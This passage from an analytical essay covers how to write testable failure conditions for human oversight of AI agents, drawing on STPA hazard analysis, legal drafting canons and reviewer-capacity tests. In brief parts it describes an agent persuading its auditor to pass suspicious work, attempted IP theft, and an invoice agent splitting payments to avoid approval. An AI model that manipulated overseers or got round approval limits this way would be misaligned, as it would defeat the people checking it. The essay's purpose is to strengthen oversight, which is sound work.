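The drafter also has to decide whether to base a disqualifying condition on the unsafe control action or on one of its causes. A cause such as an empty rota is visible in advance, while a late recall shows up only after the money has gone, unless somebody stages a test. But each unsafe action has many causes, and removing one leaves the others. When the invoice company moved its midnight payments into the reviewer's six hours, it fixed the empty rota, but the reviewer still had 54 seconds per payment. An analyst who had worked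 through the causes of a late recall would have noted both problems, the first under late feedback and the second under the reviewer's decision.

A sensible list would name the causes an assessor can check directly. It would also include a test for the unsafe action itself, to catch causes that nobody named.

### What analysts found when they applied STPA to AI

Three recent papers apply STPA to advanced AI systems. All three examine human overseers, though none was intended to produce an oversight requirement.

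In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) analysed an agent that does research inside an AI company and has access to secret code. The company does not know whether it can trust the agent, so other software and a human auditor check its work. Mylius listed six possible losses, concentrated on the theft of intellectual property, and took 18 hazards from a threat model. The published table covers four control actions and lists 15 ways these could be unsafe. Mylius traced the causes of four of the 15.

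Two of the four concern people. In one, a team detects an attempted theft but delays shutting the agent down because the company wants to finish an important project. The security staff know the procedure but lack the authority to insist on it. In the other, the agent persuades the auditor to pass work that the auditor would otherwise have found highly suspicious. Mylius traces this to an arrangement in which the agent can send the auditor persuasive text, the same auditor keeps dealing with the agent, and nobody checks the auditor's decisions.

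These causes are easy to turn into conditions that an assessor could check. Oversight might be unacceptable if a project manager can overrule a decision to stop the agent, or if nobody rechecks a sample of the reviewer's approvals. Neither condition would be obvious to someone who thought of oversight as one person who can stop the agent.

Carlucci and colleagues studied a coding agent at an imaginary AI company, which they put together from public documents. Their diagram has three controllers, which are a safety team, a software engineer and the agent itself. They identified six losses, eight hazards and seven control actions, and their table contains 22 unsafe control actions. In one of these, the safety team shuts down the agent only after it has produced harmful output. The team may have seen the problem in time but waited for an internal procedure, or the warning may have arrived late.

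An AI model helped them to generate about 250 loss scenarios. A second instance of the model grouped these into 35 types, each with a short description. Several describe reviewers:

- The controller stops examining outputs closely because the system has performed well in the past.
- Each controller assumes that another one is dealing with the problem.
- The controller has seen so many harmless oddities that a real threat no longer stands out.
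- The controller knows the safe action but would pay a personal or organisational price for taking it.

A drafter could use these as prompts for almost any oversight arrangement. But Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data, so they could not confirm that any of these happens at a real company and did not rank them.

Barrett and colleagues wrote a set of prompts instead of analysing one system in full. They described 16 loss scenarios for a simple loop in which a human controls a process that contains an AI. They expect mistakes of timing and duration to be especially hard to avoid, because an AI system can act much faster than its overseer. If feedback arrives too fast for a human to react, the human has to act on a prediction. The invoice agent's overseer, for example, would set a limit on the day's payments in the morning instead of trying to recall payments one by one.

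The prompts were tried on an imaginary intelligence agency whose AI agent reads chat messages and flags possible bomb threats. In one resulting scenario, staff check samples of the agent's work but miscalculate its error rate, so they change the settings wrongly or fail to change them when they should. In another, staff depend on the agent so heavily that they do not correct mistakes they could see. In both scenarios, the agency would pass a checklist that asked whether humans review a sample of outputs.

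### The evidence that STPA finds more

STPA is usually compared with fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from an accident and work backwards through the failures that could cause it, alone or in combination. *Hazard Analysis of Complex Spacecraft Using Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Ishimatsu, Leveson and colleagues, 2014) tested STPA on the H-II Transfer Vehicle, an uncrewed Japanese craft that carried cargo to the International Space Station. Japan's space agency had already used a fault tree in designing and certifying the craft. STPA found every hazardous scenario in the fault tree, along with causal factors that the fault tree lacked.

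Leveson's slides, *Cost-Effective Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, list 16 causal factors from this comparison, including broken components, delayed commands, missing or incorrect feedback, and a crew whose process model does not match the state of the craft. The crew's mismatch is the same kind of error as the reviewer's belief that the agent checks account numbers.

Leveson and Thomas make the much broader claim that in every evaluation against older methods, STPA found all the causes that the other methods found and many more, at a much lower cost. In some evaluations, the organisers did not tell the analysts about an accident that had already happened, and only the STPA analysis included its cause. This is a good test, because finding the cause of a real accident shows that the analysts did more than write a longer list.

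These claims call for caution because the people making them developed STPA and helped write the spacecraft study. Also, even if STPA finds every cause in a fault tree, both analyses could miss the same cause. The spacecraft study is fair evidence that STPA can reveal problems that a search for failed components does not, but we can infer little from it about whether STPA is better than a good checklist or an experienced auditor at finding bad oversight of an AI agent.

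The AI papers do not settle this either. Mylius found causes missing from an earlier safety argument for the same scenario, but that argument was presented as a sketch. He accepts that other systematic methods might have led to similar results. Carlucci and colleagues rejected fault trees without trying one, because an AI system can slip out of control gradually, with no identifiable first failure. Barrett and colleagues did not compare their framework with any other.

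STPA also takes time, although it may take less than its reputation suggests. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. If part-time meant half-time, the pilot took about 800 hours. If a bank spent 800 hours on its list of failures, instead of the 400 assumed earlier, it would need more than 42 assessments, instead of 20, before the list took less time than a standard. But Google's system was much larger, and a few days might be enough for a loop with one reviewer and three control actions.

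The results of an analysis can also delay a project. According to Leveson's slides, an analysis of an American missile defence system found so many scenarios for an accidental launch that testing and deployment were delayed by six months. The delay was presumably justified for missiles, but a company with a low-risk agent may decide to analyse only the hazard that could harm it most, which the method allows.

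### How complete the list can be

The four types of unsafe control action cover every possibility for any control action. A controller either gives a command or does not. If giving it leads to a hazard, the controller either should not have given it or gave it in the wrong form, at the wrong time or for the wrong duration. Analysts put an approval for €9,000 instead of €900 under "given" because the error has no type of its own and "given" covers whatever the other types leave out.

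This sounds more impressive than it is, because the types contain no information about the circumstances in which a command is dangerous. Suppose that six yes-or-no facts determine whether the reviewer should approve, hold or stop. For example, the supplier may or may not have confirmed the account, and the goods may or may not have arrived. Six such facts can combine in 2⁶, or 64, ways. With three control actions and four types, the full table would have

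64 × 4 × 3 = 768 cells.

Each additional fact doubles the number of combinations. Software could fill in a table of this size, but the table would omit any fact that nobody had thought of. If no analyst knows that the agent now checks only names, the reviewer's approval looks safe in all 64 combinations.

The diagram can be incomplete as well. The invoice table covers only the reviewer's actions, but the purchasing department can change a supplier's bank details and the finance manager can cut the reviewer's hours. The agent is also a controller, because it gives commands to the payment system. It could pay a €9,000 invoice in two parts of €4,500, and neither part would need approval. Analysing "approve", "hold" and "stop the agent" would not reveal this, because the table leaves out the agent's own control actions. Carlucci and colleagues did include the agent's actions, such as writing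 code and running commands.

Even with a good diagram, the results depend on the analyst. Carlucci and colleagues expect that different analysts would draw different diagrams and find different hazards from the same documents. Their own table has no entries under "wrong duration", but they may not have missed anything, because an analyst can often describe the same failure in two ways. They record the engineer's failure to remove unnecessary permissions under "not given", while another analyst might have written that the permissions lasted too long. But someone reading only the finished table can't tell whether the analysts considered an empty cell and found nothing, or never considered it.

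Carlucci and colleagues also applied two other methods to the same imaginary company and found problems that their STPA analysis did not emphasise. With one, they compared the duties described in AI companies' published safety policies and in regulation, and found that a named officer could allow a model to be used before a full audit, but nobody had the matching duty to restrict its use afterwards. With the other, they examined how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause problems even when every control works as designed. For instance, a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation before its code tends to check whether the code fits the explanation instead of judging the code independently.

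Slow change is another example. If the invoice company grows from 400 invoices a day to 600 without extending the reviewer's hours, the time for each invoice falls from 54 seconds to 36. No one has made a new mistake, and an analysis from the previous year would still describe the loop correctly. STPA can deal with gradual decline, but only if the analysts think to look for it and repeat the analysis when the volume, the agent or the staff change.

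Barrett and colleagues know of no hazard analysis technique, including STPA, that is guaranteed to find every hazard. A list of disqualifying conditions built this way can therefore show only that the arrangement has none of the failures these analysts found in this diagram, under the circumstances they considered. Readers can interpret that result only if the drafter publishes the diagram and the circumstances with the list, and marks the cells that the analysts examined and left empty. An assessor can then object, for example, that the diagram omits the purchasing department, which would be hard to notice from the conditions alone.

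A company can also roughly estimate how much its analysts have missed. It can copy the test with hidden accidents by keeping its past incidents from the analysts and checking how many of them the finished list covers. It can also have two analysts work separately and compare their results, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and fishing again. Suppose the first analyst finds 20 unsafe control actions and the second finds 15, including 12 of the first analyst's 20, or 60 per cent. If the second analyst has also found 60 per cent of all the unsafe control actions, the total is 15 ÷ 0.6, or 25. Together the two have found 23, so about two are still missing.

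The estimate will be too low if both analysts have the same blind spots. Two accountants who have never worked with AI agents might agree on almost everything and both overlook the split invoice. Choosing people with different experience would help, for instance an accountant and an engineer who knows how the agent works.

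## Writing the failure conditions as clauses

One finding about the invoice agent was that the reviewer might restart it before anyone has corrected a corrupted supplier list. Two assessors could agree that this is bad and still judge the same arrangement differently. The drafter therefore has to state what period the assessor should examine, whether the reviewer's word that the list was corrected is enough or a record is needed, and whether a single early restart is enough to reject the whole arrangement.

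### The parts of a clause

The constraint from the hazard analysis, that nobody may restart the agent before somebody has corrected the fault, tells people what to do. An assessor who arrives months later also needs to know where to look for a breach and what to do about one, so a failure clause has five parts:

- The agent and actions covered. "Payments above €20 that the invoice agent starts" includes any refunds the agent makes and leaves out the payroll system.
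- The disqualifying fact. This should be something an assessor can observe, such as a restart with no earlier repair on record.
- The period. Without one, a company could fail because of an empty rota from three years ago, or pass because it filled the rota this morning.
- The evidence. The drafter names the log or test that settles the matter, and states what follows if the log is missing.
- The consequence. The arrangement either fails automatically or fails unless the company can prove that its case is an exception.

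The disqualifying fact is usually the hardest part to write. Leveson and Thomas illustrate two common mistakes with an aircraft's automatic brakes. One is to write that the system brakes and causes a collision, which gives the outcome but omits the context. The other is to write that the system brakes because it wrongly believes the aircraft is landing, which gives the system's belief instead of the actual state. The correct version is that the system brakes during a normal takeoff, a state that someone can check for even if no collision followed.

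Leveson and Thomas write "TBD" for a number they don't yet know, as in braking that starts more than TBD seconds after touchdown. A drafter can likewise use a letter as a placeholder in the clause until somebody chooses the limit.

### Automatic failures and rebuttable presumptions

A speed limit is an automatic rule. In *Catalogs*, a 2015 essay on the forms that laws can take, Parchomovsky and Stein point out that a limit of 55 miles per hour penalises even a driver rushing a sick relative to hospital. A court could excuse that driver if the law instead banned unreasonable speed.

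A rebuttable presumption is a compromise in which, once the assessor has established the fact, the arrangement counts as unacceptable unless the company proves otherwise. American copyright law has something similar that favours the person who copies. Parchomovsky and Stein read the statute as making uses such as criticism, news reporting and teaching presumptively fair. The court then weighs four factors, including how much of the work the person used and the effect on its market, to decide whether the particular copying was fair.

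The choice between an automatic failure and a presumption depends mainly on how often the fact occurs in sound arrangements. Suppose 50 companies' arrangements share some fact, and 45 of them are bad. An automatic failure rejects all 50, including the 5 sound ones. Under a presumption, suppose assessors spend ten hours hearing each company's case, 500 hours in total, and accept the 5 sound arrangements but also, by mistake, 3 of the bad ones. That is a poor result if the agents pay out large sums. If 25 of the 50 were sound and the assessors made mistakes at the same rate, they would accept 25 sound arrangements and only one or two bad ones.

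A presumption also has to specify the proof that rebuts it. If a company can rebut it by showing "good reason", the assessor is applying a standard again, and only the burden of proof has changed.

### Three findings rewritten

The first finding is that the reviewer tries to recall a wrong payment more than an hour after it left. A weak draft would be "oversight is unacceptable if the reviewer recalls a wrong payment too late and the company loses money". This makes the outcome the disqualifying fact. A company with nobody on duty at midnight would pass as long as its suppliers kept returning money, and an assessor could reject the arrangement only after a loss. A better draft is:

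> Oversight of the invoice agent is unacceptable if, in the 90 days before the assessment, any payment above €20 left the account without a reviewer's approval and no reviewer able to recall it was on duty for at least N minutes of the following hour. The assessor determines this from the bank's payment log and the duty rota. A day for which either record is missing also counts as a failure, and no explanation excuses a failure of either kind.

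An automatic failure is less harsh than it may seem when the reviewer is off sick, because the company can easily comply by setting the agent to make no such payments unless a reviewer has logged in.

Another finding is that the reviewer approves a payment to an account that does not belong to the supplier, because the agent has checked only the supplier's name. The weak draft is "oversight is unacceptable if the reviewer wrongly believes that the agent has checked the account number". An assessor cannot inspect a belief. The company could also cure it with a memo explaining that the agent no longer checks account numbers, which would leave the reviewer better informed but still unable to check them. The better draft describes what is on the screen:

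> Oversight of the invoice agent is unacceptable if, on the day of the assessment, the reviewer can approve a payment above €5,000 without seeing its account number next to the number in the supplier register. The assessor tests this by choosing ten payments above €5,000 and watching the reviewer open them. If even one payment appears without both numbers, the oversight is unacceptable, whatever the explanation.

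This clause does not cover a fraudster who has changed the register, since the two numbers would then match. That failure needs its own clause, perhaps one about who can change the register.

For the early restart, a drafter might begin with "oversight is unacceptable if anyone restarts the agent without adequate investigation". The word "adequate" turns this back into a standard. A better draft is:

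> The assessor must presume that oversight is unacceptable if, in the 12 months before the assessment, anyone restarted the invoice agent after a reviewer had stopped it, and the fault record has no entry from before the restart that names the cause and the correction. The assessor must take the times from the agent's log and the fault record. The company can rebut the presumption only with a record, made before the restart, showing that the stop was a drill or a false alarm.

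The period is longer because a reviewer might not stop the agent even once in 90 days. The consequence is only a presumption because careful oversight normally produces some false alarms. If every restart after one meant automatic failure, the finance manager would have a reason to discourage the reviewer from pressing stop.

### What a closed list implies

A company that adopts only these three clauses has a closed list, and its staff may infer that anything not on it is acceptable. Lawyers call this inference *expressio unius est exclusio alterius*, which means that naming one item of a group excludes the others.

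The US Supreme Court's decision in *Esteras v. United States* (2025) depended on this inference. American judges can revoke a person's supervised release, a period of monitoring after prison. The statute lists the sentencing factors for them to consider but omits retribution for the original offence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Retribution Tied to the Original Offense Cannot Factor into Supervised Release Revocation*, five federal appeals courts had allowed judges to consider retribution despite this omission, while three had forbidden or limited it. The Supreme Court decided seven to two that judges may not consider it.

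A drafter should assume that readers will draw the inference in some places but not in others. A clause that forbids unattended payments "at night and at weekends" suggests that they are allowed during the reviewer's lunch break. The third clause of the model requirement for the invoice agent blocks this inference by stating that the absence of listed failures does not show that oversight is effective. Sometimes the inference is useful. Naming payments of €20 or less as an exception suggests that there are no others, which is probably what the drafter wants.

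### Catalogs

Parchomovsky and Stein call an open list a "catalog" and treat it as a third kind of legal command, alongside rules and standards. A catalog names two or more cases with a recognisable common feature, then adds a residual clause such as "and the like" to cover unnamed cases that share it.

Their example, adapted from a Michigan statute, is a ban on leaving "an unattended dog, cat, or another pet" in a parked vehicle. The named cases work as a rule, because a court cannot excuse somebody who left a dog in a car, whatever the circumstances. The court can extend the ban to animals such as rabbits and hamsters, but not to an alligator, even an adopted one, because the named animals limit "pet" to the kinds people ordinarily keep at home for company, entertainment or protection. Under the catalog, the judge asks only whether people ordinarily keep alligators as pets, whereas a standard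 would let the judge ask whether protecting them would reduce cruelty.

The form saves the drafter from listing every kind of case, and courts can add to it. When a court decides that an unnamed case belongs, that case has the same standing as the named ones and makes their common feature clearer to the next court. Parchomovsky and Stein contrast this with rules, which legislatures could update in theory but rarely do, because updating them is administratively and politically difficult.

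### How named cases limit general words

The limit on "another pet" applies a canon of interpretation called *ejusdem generis* ("of the same kind"), under which courts read general words at the end of a list in light of the specific words before them. The US Supreme Court's *Fischer v. United States* (2024) illustrates it with a zoo sign that tells visitors not to pet, feed, yell at or throw things at the animals, "or otherwise disturb them". A visitor who eats lunch in front of a hungry gorilla may well disturb it but has not disobeyed the sign, because all the named acts involve direct interaction with the animals.

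Prosecutors in the case had charged a man over the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, using a provision of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. One paragraph of the provision punishes people who destroy or alter records to keep them out of an official proceeding, and the next punishes anyone who "otherwise obstructs, influences, or impedes" a proceeding. Six justices limited the second paragraph to interference with records and other things used in the proceeding, such as testimony. The other three would have applied it to a riot that stopped the proceeding. They thought the canon didn't fit because the two paragraphs were separate prohibitions with different verbs and objects.

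The layout of a requirement can therefore affect its meaning. Earlier items in a list probably limit a residual clause at the end of the same sentence, but they may not limit one in its own numbered paragraph. In a concurring opinion, Justice Jackson quoted a warning from a treatise that lawyers who put a general term after specific ones, without meaning the specific ones to limit it, "may be guilty of malpractice". Assessors inside a company don't have to follow the canons, but the Court's majority regards them as common sense about how people use lists, so assessors will often read a list the same way.

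The US Supreme Court's *Bullock v. BankChampaign* (2013) shows how far the specific items in a list can narrow a broad word beside them. Randy Bullock managed a family trust whose only asset was his father's life insurance policy. He borrowed from the trust three times and repaid everything with interest. A state court found that he had used his position for his own benefit, though apparently without malice, and ordered him to pay over what he had gained. He then filed for bankruptcy, which normally cancels debts, but the bankruptcy code makes an exception for debts arising from "fraud or defalcation while acting in a fiduciary capacity, embezzlement, or larceny".

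The justices unanimously held that "defalcation" requires the person to have known that the conduct was improper or to have been grossly reckless about it, because fraud, embezzlement and larceny all involve wrongful intent. They rejected a broader reading, found in some dictionaries, that covers an innocent failure to meet an obligation. The term is still not redundant, because it covers breaches of trust that involve no false statement and no taking of property. The Court sent the case back for the lower court to apply this test to Bullock.

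Parchomovsky and Stein treat the provision as a catalog with "defalcation" as its general category, though the example is imperfect because that word comes in the middle of the list. The Court relied on a related canon, *noscitur a sociis*, under which a word takes its meaning from its neighbours. Parchomovsky and Stein also describe decisions under a catalog as free of policy. That does not quite fit this decision, because one of the Court's reasons was that it saw no strong policy grounds for refusing relief to people who were not at fault, such as amateurs running small family trusts.

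Fraud, embezzlement and larceny, the cases named in *Bullock*, have more than one feature in common. All three harm a victim, and a court that had chosen this feature would have included honest mistakes. Parchomovsky and Stein accept that when the named cases share more than one feature, courts must look at the context and purpose of the law.

In a similar example from tax law, Americans could deduct losses from "fire, storm, shipwreck, or other casualty", and courts decided that the common feature was suddenness. Owners whose 22 coconut palms died of a slow disease could not deduct the loss, but an owner who lost pine trees to a sudden beetle attack could. If an oversight requirement named only sudden failures, such as a crashed screen or a missed shift, an assessor might exclude a slow one, such as permissions that nobody updates as staff leave. A drafter can avoid this by stating in the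 requirement what the listed failures have in common.

A list of named cases can also leave out something just as dangerous. Texas has a duty to warn drivers of "special defects such as excavations or obstructions". After a driver lost control on loose gravel and died, the state's supreme court held that gravel was not a special defect because it neither makes a hole in the road nor blocks it. Parchomovsky and Stein approve of the decision, but a drafter who wants to prevent deaths might prefer a different list.

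### A residual clause for the invoice agent

The three clauses about duty hours, the approval screen and restarts have a common feature. Each describes a way for a payment to become final when nobody was in a position to catch a mistake. With an empty rota, no one could look in time. Without the account numbers, the reviewer could look but not recognise the fraud. After an early restart, the supplier register may still be false, so comparing the numbers proves nothing. The residual clause might read:

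> Oversight of the invoice agent is also unacceptable if, for any other reason, a payment above €20 can become final when no single person could have opened it in time, seen the details needed to recognise a mistake, and stopped it. The clauses on duty hours, the approval screen and restarts give examples of such reasons. The assessor decides this from the agent's permissions, screens and logs for the 90 days before the assessment. The company can rebut the finding by naming a person who could have done all three.

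Suppose the company lets the reviewer recall payments of up to €2,000 but requires the finance manager's consent for anything larger. The manager sees only a weekly count and often replies the next day. A wrong payment of €4,000 is sent without approval and becomes final in an hour, while the reviewer who has spotted it waits for an answer. No single person could have both recognised the mistake and stopped it, so the clause rightly covers this arrangement. If the drafter had written only "or any similar failure", the company could have argued that the named cases all concern timing and information, and that a lack of authority is not similar.

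Now suppose the company delays every payment by two days. The reviewer can open any payment, see both account numbers and block it, but examines only a sample, so most payments become final unexamined. The residual clause does not forbid this arrangement, because the reviewer could have opened and blocked any payment. That is the right result if the sample is well chosen. A looser clause, such as "or if payments otherwise become final without examination", would have forbidden the arrangement.

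The clause also doesn't cover the reviewer who has 54 seconds per payment, because that reviewer can open, read and stop any single payment. The general standard still has to cover overload, unless the drafter limits the number of payments per hour. Arrangements designed to get around the clauses may need a separate anti-abuse provision.

A company has less warning of a failure under the residual clause than of a named one, so it would be fair to give the company time to fix the problem before the agent has to stop.

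### The objection that vagueness returns

A list of failures was supposed to spare assessors from arguing over words like "effective", but a residual clause seems to bring back the same kind of argument. The federal Armed Career Criminal Act is good evidence for this objection. The Act imposes longer sentences on people with three convictions for a "violent felony". Its definition named burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives, and added any felony that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury". In 2008, the US Supreme Court tried to limit this residual clause by reading it alongside the named crimes, and decided that drunk driving was too unlike them to count. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Court struck the clause down as unconstitutionally vague. Little explains in *The Court strikes down the ACCA’s residual clause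 as vague* that the rulings of the previous decade had been so uneven that the Court thought only guesswork was left.

*The Association Game*, a note in the *Virginia Law Review*, adds that the common theme of a list is hard to identify, and that some scholars suspect judges of choosing a theme that suits their politics. It recommends that judges set out several possible themes and explain how the context supports their choice. An assessor could do the same in a few lines of the report.

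Parchomovsky and Stein, who wrote before *Johnson*, argue that the named cases leave a court only "weak" discretion. The court must compare the new case with the named ones on the facts, and it may not ask which result would be best for society. They conclude that an adequately drafted catalog is "neither vague nor malleable".

This is too confident as a general claim, because the Court compared new crimes with the named ones and still had to guess. But the result may depend on the kind of feature the drafter chooses. "Serious potential risk" is a matter of degree. Parchomovsky and Stein's best example is the Clean Air Act, which names nearly 200 pollutants and extends to compounds that contain a named chemical, so a chemist can settle a dispute in a laboratory. Little's title also raises the possibility that the real problem was the "categorical" approach, which required judges to assess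 a type of crime in the abstract instead of what the defendant had done. An assessor can examine a real arrangement to decide whether some person could have opened, understood and stopped a payment. That task is closer to the chemist's than to the judges', though people can still disagree about which details a reviewer needs.

The invoice company could manage without a residual clause, because its general standard already covers failures that nobody has listed. The clause adds only that a company cannot make up for such a failure with strengths elsewhere. A requirement with no general standard needs a residual clause much more.

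A test like Diver's, in which five assessors judge the same 20 unlisted arrangements, would show whether the residual clause is worth having. The five form ten pairs, so there are 200 comparisons. Suppose the pairs agree in 150 (75 per cent) when they apply the residual clause and in 140 (70 per cent) when they apply the general standard. Coin tosses would agree about half the time, so neither figure is impressive, and a gain of five points hardly justifies another clause. If the pairs agreed in 90 per cent of comparisons under the residual clause, the drafter would have a good reason to keep it.

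## Setting limits and testing whether they are crossed

The clause on unattended payments requires a reviewer to be on duty for "at least N minutes" of the hour after a payment leaves the account. A reviewer could meet the requirement by logging in for one minute each hour if N is 1, but any short break would violate it if N is 60. The drafter can work out a sensible figure from how long a proper check takes and how many payments need one.

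### Whether the reviewer has enough time

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on AI output in fields where mistakes are very costly, states the limit on human review as an inequality. V is the number of outputs that need review in a given period, L is the time it takes to review one properly, and C is the reviewer time available. Proper review is possible only if

V × L ≤ C

The invoice reviewer has 54 seconds per payment. If a proper check takes three minutes, V × L is 1,200 minutes for the day's 400 payments, but C is only 360 minutes. The reviewer can properly check 120 payments, and the other 280 get a glance or nothing. A better screen that cut the check to two minutes would raise the number to 180, which is still less than half of the payments.

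A daily total can hide a shortage, because the company can recall a payment only within an hour. Suppose the agent makes just 120 payments a day but sends 60 of them at nine o'clock. The reviewer can check 20 before ten, and the other 40 become final unexamined. The condition should therefore compare work and time hour by hour:

> Oversight of the invoice agent is unacceptable if, in any hour of the 90 days before the assessment, the reviewers on duty had too little time to check all the payments the company relied on them to examine, allowing three minutes per payment. The assessor takes the figures from the payment log and the duty rota. An hour with either record missing counts as a failure.

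Failing a company for one bad hour is reasonable only because the company can easily prevent it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says that when the load exceeds the reviewers' capacity, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. An invoice agent that waits whenever the queue is full will never breach the clause, however many invoices arrive.

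N comes from the same calculation. If the agent may send at most 12 unapproved payments above €20 in any hour, checking them takes up to 36 minutes and recalling the wrong ones takes perhaps four more, so N is 40.

The company could also comply by sending the reviewer fewer payments, such as the 120 riskiest, which may even improve oversight. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request, and finds that sending more actions for approval can be less safe, because a malicious one may arrive when the reviewer is approving everything. This finding comes from a mathematical model, not from observing real people. Microsoft has also argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to people, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The general standard must still determine whether the other 280 payments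 are safe without review.

The drafter also needs evidence for the three minutes. One method, adapted from *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, is to have people judge past cases with plenty of time and compare what they catch with what they catch under a normal load. Suppose reviewers catch 18 of 20 wrong payments with no time limit, 17 at three minutes each and 9 at 54 seconds. Those results would make three minutes easy to defend. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners that supports the general pattern that reviewers catch less when they have less time. After promotions that cut the hours allotted to each application, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

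A company may have no backlog even when it has too little reviewer time. *Queue & AI* (2026), which applies the mathematics of queues to AI-assisted work, explains that reviewers do less checking as the queue grows, because each minute spent on one output then delays more outputs behind it. The invoice reviewer could clear the queue every evening by spending 54 seconds on each payment. An assessor should therefore calculate the reviewer time needed by multiplying the volume by the time a sound check takes, rather than by the time reviewers actually took.

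### Planting errors

A reviewer with enough time may still review poorly. A seeded-error test places known errors in the material a reviewer checks and measures how many the reviewer catches. Mitchell and colleagues call these errors "canaries" and treat a missed one as direct evidence that the reviewer's judgement has declined.

For the invoice agent, an assessor could mix the errors from the hazard analysis into the day's payments: duplicate payments, changed account numbers and charges for goods that never arrived. The assessor would set the payment system to block any that the reviewer approves. The reviewer would know that such tests happen but not when. If the company can't guarantee the block, the assessor should run the test in a copy of the system.

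The result depends on where the assessor plants the errors. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes spreading them across all of an agent's activity and measuring the share that neither AI monitors nor people catch. Suppose the invoice reviewer examines 120 of the 400 payments, chosen at random, and catches 80 per cent of the errors among them. A test confined to those 120 payments gives a catch rate of 80 per cent, but a test across all 400 gives 24 per cent (0.3 × 0.8), which is a much better guide to how much money the company will lose.

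*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* also proposes measuring how long a monitor takes to flag an agent's action, how long a person then takes to look at the flag, and how long somebody then takes to fix the problem. If these stages take 25, 30 and 10 minutes at the invoice company, the fix comes 65 minutes after the action, when the payment is already final. The assessor should count an error as caught only if the reviewer stopped the payment before it became final.

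### How many errors are enough

Suppose a reviewer catches only five of 20 seeded errors. This could be bad luck. If the reviewer's true catch rate is one half, each error is like a coin toss, and the chance of catching five or fewer is

(1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 + 4,845 + 15,504) ÷ 2²⁰ = 21,700 ÷ 1,048,576 ≈ 2%

The bracketed terms are the numbers of ways to catch 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 of the 20 errors. A reviewer whose true rate is above one half would be even less likely to score this low, so the result is strong evidence that the true rate is below one half.

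Suppose a company wants to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its reviewer misses fewer than 5 per cent of errors. If the true miss rate were exactly 5 per cent, the chance of catching n seeded errors in a row would be 0.95ⁿ. The company needs enough errors to bring this chance below 5 per cent. It is 5.1 per cent for 58 errors and 4.8 per cent for 59, so the company needs 59 seeded errors and no misses. If the reviewer misses one, the company needs 93 in total.

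Twenty errors were enough to prove a failure because of where the drafter set the limit, not because the requirement was worded negatively. "The reviewer must catch at least half" is a positive requirement, and catching 15 of 20 errors supports it exactly as strongly as catching five counts against it. "Oversight is unacceptable if the reviewer misses more than 5 per cent" is negative, yet a company that has to disprove this failure still needs to test the reviewer on 59 errors.

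| Miss rate that the company must show it is below | Seeded errors needed, with no miss, for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

Good reviewers can also fail tests of strict limits. A reviewer who misses 3 per cent of errors on average is within a 5 per cent limit, but has only a 17 per cent chance of catching 59 in a row. A reviewer who misses 1 per cent has a 55 per cent chance.

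When the limit is one half and the test uses 20 errors, many results are inconclusive. The table gives the chance of each result for reviewers of different ability, rounded to whole percentages.

| True catch rate | Catches 5 or fewer | Catches 6 to 14 | Catches 15 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| 39% | 15% | 85% | 0% |
| 50% | 2% | 96% | 2% |
| 80% | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| 95% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

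If the assessor has to prove the failure, a reviewer who misses six errors in ten will usually pass. If the company has to prove that its reviewer catches at least half, it will fail one time in five even with a reviewer who catches 80 per cent. Testing with more errors would make the result more reliable. With 100 errors, the assessor could fail any reviewer who catches 39 or fewer, again with about a 2 per cent risk of failing one who catches half. A reviewer who catches 39 per cent on average would then fail slightly more than half the time.

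All these figures depend on the assumptions that the errors are equally hard to spot and that catching one does not affect the chance of catching the next. Experiments on real reviewers give reason to doubt both.

### What reviewers catch

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible check in two, and passed the check but contained a silent defect in two. The researchers told participants in the instructions that passing the check did not guarantee correct code. Participants fixed 28 (39 per cent) of the 71 silent defects with a usable result.

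In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the compulsory check, but in 23 of these they did only something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could expose the defect, and in five of those they misread it. An activity log would have shown many of these participants doing checks. Their confidence was no better a guide, since they rated it four or five out of five in 34 of 43 failures.

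The share of defects fixed ranged from 8 per cent on the hardest task to 75 per cent on the easiest, so an assessor could largely determine the result by choosing which errors to seed. The drafter should specify the mix of errors in advance and set a separate limit for any type that matters especially. For example, if ten of the seeded errors are changed account numbers, a reviewer who catches half of such errors on average has only about a 1 per cent chance of catching one or none.

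Participants also fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The lower figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. But it suggests that a reviewer who has just found one planted error will look harder for the next, and that an assessor should space them out. At one per working day, 20 errors take four weeks and 59 take about 12, which still fits into the 90 days before an assessment.

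The medical study behind Bauer's figure of 45.5 per cent gives a more favourable picture. In *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023) had 40 clinicians diagnose the same 200 knee scans with and without AI, in random order and two weeks apart. The AI raised their accuracy from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent. They made 290 mistakes in 8,000 assisted diagnoses. In 132 of those mistakes, or 45.5 per cent, a clinician who had been right without the AI followed its wrong answer.

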